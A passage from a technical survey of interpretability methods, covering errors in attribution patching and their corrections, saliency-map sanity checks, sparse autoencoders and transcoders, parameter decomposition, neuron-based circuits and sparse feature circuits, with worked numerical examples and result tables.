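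Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and makes a new estimate each time. In a model with $L$ layers, a component's score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the neuron's whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is $1.10/11 = 0.10$. It matches the real effect only by coincidence, since the method only aims to keep such a neuron from dropping out of the ranking.

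GradDrop takes up to $L$ additional backward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had underestimated most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so this can't explain its underestimate, but two indirect effects may have cancelled.

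AtP\*, which combines both remedies, makes most sense for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation depends heavily on the exact prompt, so it matters less when a researcher averages over many. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive effects on some prompts do not offset negative effects on others.

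To check what the gradient-based ranking has missed, researchers patch random groups of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of groups that include it with that of groups that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the size of any effect they overlooked. This method assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable for redundant components.

### Measured agreement with activation patching

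Kramár and colleagues judged their methods by how quickly they found the most important components, not by how accurately they estimated the size of each effect. Direct comparisons of estimated and actual effect sizes have given very different results.

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation flattens such a line even when neither set of numbers is larger overall. If the fit used ordinary least squares, the correlation was about 0.52, and a slope of 0.531 means that the two sets had almost the same spread. The evidence of overestimation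 is better for a few outlying connections. When Syed and colleagues moved these gradually from their original to their altered values, the metric curved downward, so a straight line with the initial slope ended too high.

The agreement between estimated and exact effects can range from nearly perfect to very weak, even for two models of the same kind. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the text. Then they restored the original activations layer by layer in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the change in the error of the predicted movement. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was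 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. The rank correlations were similar, 0.972 and 0.097, so attribution patching did not even rank the effects correctly in π0.5.

The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with a reversed direction, such as "right" in place of "left". For these, attribution patching predicted small positive effects in several layers where exact patching found clearly negative ones. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation to only 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the reversed directions trigger a threshold or saturation effect, and that the underestimates in early layers come from non-linear effects that build up through the rest of the network. Depth alone can't be the reason, because the corresponding part of GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers and the estimates there were accurate. Without a known cause, a researcher can't tell in advance whether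 the estimates will be accurate for her model, so she needs to check them against a sample of exact patches.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang analyse the error using the next term of the Taylor series. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the patched activation (the Hessian),

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\mathsf T} H d + \text{remainder},$$

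where $\Delta$ is the exact effect, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the attribution-patching estimate and $d$ is the change in the activation. For small patches the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

Take $M(a) = a^2$ with $a = 1$ and $d = 1$. The slope is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true change is $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$, which makes up the difference. Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score that compares the correction with the estimate,

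$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|d^{\mathsf T} H d|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|} = \frac{2}{2 \times 2} = 0.5.$$

The missing term is half as large as the estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, but near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

The correction is exact here because $a^2$ has no terms above second order. For $M(a) = a^3$ with the same values, the true change is 7, the estimate is 3 and the corrected estimate is 6. A researcher can reduce the remaining error by dividing the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each. Two steps give 6.75, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25. In general, the upper bound on the error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$.

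In the saturated attention example, the reliability score is about 4, a clear warning. But a single correction raises the predicted fall in the attention weight only from 0.02 to 0.10, while the real fall is 0.88. Using five steps gives a predicted fall of 0.92. For the function at the start, the slope and curvature are both zero at $x = 2$, so a single correction adds nothing, and a method has to use other points along the path to succeed.

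### Where the error arises

The main source of error is in the later layers, rather than in the non-linear function right next to the patched component. Zhang and Wang tested this for neurons by comparing the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the metric after the signal had passed through the whole network. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own function led to errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

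Zhang and Wang overgeneralize when they conclude that earlier remedies such as AtP\* are incomplete because they deal only with local curvature. GradDrop changes how the gradient passes through later layers, and recomputing the attention weights makes sense for keys and queries, where the saturated softmax comes immediately after the patched vector. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their experiments because it scores different components.

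The table shows some of their results. The error is the average for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The "names" task uses sentences like the one with "Mary" and "John", and the "facts" task replaces one word of a factual prompt with a random word.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
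|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The correction worked well on name prompts in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error, and it took several smaller steps to fix this. On factual prompts, much of the error remained with every method, perhaps because swapping in a random word changes the activations more than swapping one name for another.

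In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranked head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, 7th. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head had a reliability score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The correction improved the overall ranking only slightly, because attribution patching had already found 19 of the 20 most important heads. With the correction, it found all 20.

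### The cost of the correction

One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, but computing the curvature along each patch takes another backward pass per component. Exactly patching a component takes only one forward pass, which is about half as much computation. A researcher who wants an accurate figure for a particular head would therefore do better to patch it, as Zhang and Wang had to do anyway to measure their errors.

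One proposal saves time by correcting only the components with high reliability scores. On the names task in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score contains $d^{\mathsf T} H d$, the same quantity as the correction, so scoring every component already takes the work of correcting each one once. The 28% figure apparently excludes that work. The score is more useful for deciding where to take several steps or run an exact patch. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

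*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the others. This is possible because the errors follow patterns. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of components with high and low estimates, finds the median error and adds it to the estimate for every unpatched component. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.50, it adds 0.02, so the one large error doesn't distort the correction. It then uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

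With 256 exact patches per layer for the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The gains were greater for averages over many prompts, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. When Zhang and colleagues measured each attention head's typical error on earlier prompts and added it to the average estimate for new ones, the error fell by 75% to 79% on factual completion. This required no exact patches on the new prompts, but the earlier measurements save computing time overall only if the analysis covers enough prompts, which can mean a few thousand. Better estimates for separate components also don't guarantee a more faithful circuit, since patching several components together can have a different effect from patching each one alone.

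### Relevance patching and integrated gradients

Another approach changes the backward pass so that it no longer computes an ordinary gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, ideally keeping the total the same. In a transformer, this mostly means treating quantities such as the attention weights and the number by which normalization divides the residual stream as constants during the backward pass.

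The rule for activation functions shows why this can help with saturation. The activation function GELU computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is between 0 and 1. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant and uses it in place of the slope. This constant is the output divided by the input, which is the average slope between zero and $x$. For the function at the start of this section, dividing the output by the input gives $f(2)/2 = 1/2$, which correctly predicts a change of $-2 \times 1/2 = -1$. Where the network multiplies two activations, RelP halves the gradient to each. For $a \times b$ with both inputs at 1, the two contributions then add up to the actual output, 1, instead of the 2 that ordinary gradients give.

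Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patches on 100 pairs of "Mary" and "John" prompts in eight models. RelP's improvement over attribution patching was greatest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Correlation does not measure whether the estimates have the right size, but attribution patching's estimates here did not match even the pattern of the exact effects.

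The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers, perhaps partly because the backward pass treats attention weights as constants. In GPT-2 small, some heads influence the answer mainly by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, and such a backward pass leaves out that influence. For the same reason, it would give every query and key a score of zero, although Kramár and colleagues found that recomputing attention helped most for queries and keys.

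RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching, while integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on its path. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two by using each to find the SAE features with which Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 points, and somewhat more faithful when they were built from neurons instead of features. RelP therefore needs less compute for at least similar faithfulness if suitable rules exist for the model, while integrated gradients works on any network that has gradients. For single heads, integrated gradients was about as accurate as Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, which takes the same number of backward passes by their count. Zhang and Wang ruled out integrated gradients for models with 8 billion parameters or more because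 each task would take about 25 days on one graphics card. They didn't test RelP, so there is no direct comparison between it and the second-order correction.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected more basically that relevance propagation lacks implementation invariance. Ordinary gradients have this property because of the chain rule, which does not hold for the average slopes that relevance propagation uses. This matters less to a researcher studying the internal components of one particular network, but it means RelP's scores can depend on how a calculation is written as well as on its result.

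### Scrambling the weights

Changes to the backward pass can also produce scores that barely depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. At each stage, they compared the new saliency map with the original. A map that explains what the network has learned should change greatly when that learning is removed.

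Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using the classifier. They looked convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

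With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird was still visible after the weights in several layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are. The signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, depend on the weights but are easy to overlook in a map.

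In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work confirmed part of this and disputed the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested with an unmodified backward pass produced different maps when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was random. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector highlight much the same pixels. The paper instead used pictures with several objects,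 where the task determined which one mattered. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network. Plain gradients did the same, so this version of the test did not favor either method.

Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed considerably with randomized weights, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. A map must depend on the weights to explain what a network has learned, but that dependence doesn't show that the map is correct. Plain gradients also pass the test, yet Hooker and colleagues found them worse than random selection at identifying informative pixels. Comparing scores with exact patches, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for RelP, is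 a stricter test because it also reveals errors in the sign and ranking of effects.

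## Why researchers learn new units before testing them

Activation patching and its gradient estimates score components that a researcher has already chosen, so she needs another way to choose them. The network's own neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Ablating such a neuron disturbs everything it contributes to, so even an exact measurement of the effect can be hard to interpret.

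The usual reason for learning new units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction in its activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) presents this hypothesis as the main motivation for SAEs. On this view, the network itself uses these directions, called "true features", and an SAE's learned features are an attempt to find them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. A single neuron can be polysemantic by accident, even in a network with random weights, whereas superposition describes how a whole layer stores information.

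### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three true features as directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

When only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the two neurons have the values in $f_2$. The next layer can recover each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. The three results are −1/2, 1 and −1/2, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 0, 1 and 0. This works when any one feature is active alone, but if features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the next layer recovers each at only half its strength. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that few features are active at a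 time.

The table shows the strengths that the next layer recovers for features 1, 2 and 3 after the researcher sets a neuron to zero.

| Active feature | Both neurons present | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deleting either neuron affects more than one feature. Deleting neuron 1 erases feature 1 and weakens the other two, and deleting neuron 2 makes features 2 and 3 impossible to tell apart.

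To fix this, the researcher needs to know each feature's strength on each input as well as its direction. Feature 1 points along neuron 1, so setting the activations along $f_1$ to zero has the same side effects as deleting the neuron. If she also knows the strength of feature 1, she can subtract exactly what it contributed and change nothing when it is inactive. An SAE is meant to supply both the directions and the strengths.

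### Training a sparse autoencoder

The researcher first runs a large body of text through the network and collects the activations $x$ at one point, such as the residual stream after layer 12. The SAE then processes each activation in two steps. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most strengths to zero. Its decoder adds up the features in proportion to their strengths,

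$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned feature. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the second penalizes the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without a sparsity requirement, the SAE could reconstruct the activations in infinitely many ways, most of which would use many features at once. In the two-neuron example, if the encoder and decoder both contain $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ and the rule is a ReLU, the SAE reproduces every single-feature activation exactly.

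The penalty on the sum also pushes down the strengths of features that should be active, so later versions control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

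Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The SAEs had 73,728 features for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

At this point the features have no names, so researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to write a description. To score the description, they give it to a language model with new examples and measure how well the model picks out the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues mainly used a version called fuzzing, in which the model judges whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the output of the network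 being studied.

Testing a learned unit requires an intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into Gemma-2-2B by writing each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, $x = \hat{x} + e$. Because it computes $e$ on the original prompt and holds it fixed, the model's output stays the same until someone changes a feature. A researcher can then intervene on any feature but can't test anything the SAE left in $e$.

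### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point, but it leaves out how the network computes them. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A few transcoder features thus replace thousands of neurons. Researchers can also multiply the direction one feature adds to the residual stream by the encoder weights of a later feature. If they leave out normalization, this gives a weight between the two features that is the same for every prompt. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several layers, and researchers use such features to build attribution graphs.

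Even when features are interpretable, the weights between them can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic, rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. One feature is active mainly at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Interference weights like these arise because many features share a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01, so most of them hardly matter on real text. But the remaining helpful weights still outnumbered the original network's parameters, so the learned units did not produce a short description of this tiny model.

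### No labels and no hypothesis

SAEs spread largely because researchers can train them on activations alone, whereas distributed alignment search also requires a hypothesis. An SAE can therefore find features that nobody thought to look for. As examples, Korznikov and colleagues cite features for DNA sequences and legal terms in early studies of small transformers. Researchers can also reuse the same SAE for any number of later tasks.

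The method also benefits from more compute, because a larger dictionary trained on more text can reconstruct activations more accurately. By 2024, researchers had applied it to two leading models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes a hope from 2022 that such methods could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". A complete list might let researchers check, for example, that a model never lies. But this hope depends on there being one correct list and on sparse autoencoder training finding it.

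### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose tested this assumption by training SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, but from different random initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For an MLP in Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training increased the fraction. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

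Agreement between training runs also depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU rule, and found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions, so a clear label does not show that another training run would find the same feature.

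Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a less discouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features came back in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. To allow for the lower frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

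Together, the unstable features occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. This seems similar to how any two perpendicular axes can describe the points in a plane equally well. A researcher can therefore train several SAEs and trust the recurring features more. Recurrence still doesn't prove that the network uses a feature, since it could also come from a bias that all the SAEs share.

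### Interpretable features in random networks

If learned features reveal what a network has learned, they should look much worse in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored almost as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

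A likely reason is that text is already sparse, because any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve this sparsity. The SAE then finds features that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings. The description scores missed this difference. Differences between trained and random networks were also clearer in small language models and, in an earlier study, in models that play chess. The result discredits the average description score as evidence of learned computation, much as scrambling the weights discredited some saliency maps, but it does not show that all SAE features are artefacts.

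Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they set the decoder directions at random and let each move only a little during training, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In their tests, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. They were as good at changing one fact about a subject without changing others (0.73 compared with 0.72).

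This is a serious warning about the tests, but the restricted SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the start, so training could change the directions a lot. The encoder was also trained without this restriction.

Artificial data give a more direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time, then trained four types of SAE on them with the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all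 the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three still found almost none. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions. Real networks may have fewer or better separated features than this dataset, so these percentages can't be applied to them directly.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, and omitting that part can make the model much worse. When researchers replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues cite this figure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) for comparison with their own method.

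In 2024, Wes Gurnee used perturbation to test whether an SAE's reconstruction errors were harmless noise. He replaced an activation $x$ in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measured how much the model's predictions changed. He then did the same with a random point at the same distance from $x$. The reconstruction changed the predictions much more, so the SAE's errors seemed to lie in directions the model was unusually sensitive to.

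Daniel (2024) repeated the experiment with a different kind of random change. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Daniel generated artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, then changed activations in the direction of the difference between two artificial ones. In layer 6, these changes affected the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did. In other layers, the errors sometimes had a larger effect and sometimes a smaller one. Using the difference between two real activations gave similar results.

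SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful, but they do roughly as much damage as realistic changes of the same size, so shrinking them should improve the model's predictions. Daniel also moved activations along the learned features. This always had more effect than moving them in an arbitrary random direction, but whether it had more effect than moving them in a realistic random direction depended on the type of SAE and its sparsity. A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a feature, unless the comparison is with a realistic direction.

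### Splitting the weights

Activations are the results of a computation that the network's weights carry out. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers should study the computation itself. Parameter decomposition does this by splitting the weights into a sum of simpler pieces.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting a network's weights into pieces. The pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each piece should be simple. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread over several layers but still form a single piece. Removing that piece should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve the fact. Finding the necessary pieces exactly would take a forward pass for every combination of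 ablations, so the paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates each piece's importance with gradients. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but every piece takes as much memory as the whole network.

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper version, SPD. It splits each weight matrix separately,

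$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\mathsf T},$$

where each piece multiplies the vector $U_c$ by the dot product of $V_c$ with the input. They also dropped gradient attribution, because it is often a poor estimate of causal importance. Instead, a small network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. During training, SPD multiplies every piece by a random number between its $g$ and 1, and penalizes any resulting change in the output. A second penalty pushes $g$ towards zero. A piece can therefore have a low importance only if the network still works when SPD weakens or removes it, along with random amounts of other unimportant pieces.

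Perturbation thus helps define the units as well as test them afterwards, although SPD still uses gradients to adjust the pieces. Other researchers have instead relied more on gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for sparse directions in weight space by reconstructing gradients.

Random ablations can easily miss the most damaging combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, therefore also searches for combinations of ablations that change the output as much as possible, and trains the pieces to withstand them. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD should treat both as important.

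In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD found about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 used at each token. Many of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is not always the right unit either. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the same model had after 12% of its training.

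VPD's pieces withstand a short search for damaging ablations much better than a long one. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but it's still unclear how far researchers can trust the claim that the unimportant pieces do nothing. VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no clear lead when both used the same one.

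### Neurons as the baseline

All these methods assume that neurons are a poor place to start. Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) by comparing circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether "The parents" is followed by "are" or "is". To test each circuit's faithfulness, they mean-ablated everything outside it. They then ablated the circuit itself and checked that the logit difference disappeared.

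Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual comparison. Earlier studies had represented "neurons" by the numbers in an MLP's output, each of which combines contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, which closed the remaining gap to SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

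Arora and colleagues also found intermediate steps of reasoning in neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study had found the same categories in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

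These results undercut one common reason for training SAEs, that circuits made of neurons are too large. Neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so anyone proposing a new dictionary should show that it outperforms them. But a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 alone is a complete circuit for feature 1, yet deleting it also disturbs features 2 and 3. The agreement test would not detect such side effects because it measures only the choice between two verb forms. Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group them.

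The result weakens the case for learned units more than the case for gradients, because Arora and colleagues needed a gradient-based score to choose which neurons to ablate. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the score identified the 200 that mattered.

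## Attribution graphs and their checks by intervention

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs at three points in each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE has 32,768 features, which makes about 590,000 features in total, even though the model is very small. Patching every feature on many pairs of prompts would take too long, so they used gradients to select which features to examine and then tested the result by ablation. Anthropic later took the same approach with a much larger model.

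### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues measured the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" on prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They inserted the SAEs and their error terms into the forward pass, so the backward pass gave the gradient of this metric with respect to each feature and error term. They used the gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one from one prompt to the other. Plain attribution patching was accurate except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects, so they used integrated gradients with 10 points instead.

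A circuit also needs connections. For a feature $u$ that influences a later feature $d$, the estimated effect of the connection on the metric $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot \Delta u,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the change that the patch makes to $u$. Suppose $u$ changes by −1, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the metric by 2. The estimate is then −1. If 0.2 of that 0.5 reaches $d$ through some feature in between, the researcher subtracts it, which leaves −0.6 for the direct connection. The circuit consists of the features, error terms and connections whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

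To test their circuits, Marks and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside them from layer 2 onwards. Fewer than 100 nodes (features or error terms) preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb form, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favored the features for two reasons. First, each error term counted as one node even though it is a whole vector rather than a single direction, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the model. Second, the "neurons" were the individual numbers in each component's output, and Arora and colleagues later showed that this choice makes neuron circuits much larger than necessary.

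A circuit small enough for people to read may leave out much of what the model does. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Judging by the labels, the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries this information past the end of the clause, and promotes the matching verb form. But the 86 nodes accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

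The most practical test used ablation to repair a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found a circuit of 67 features, read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. The table shows the results on data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

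| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
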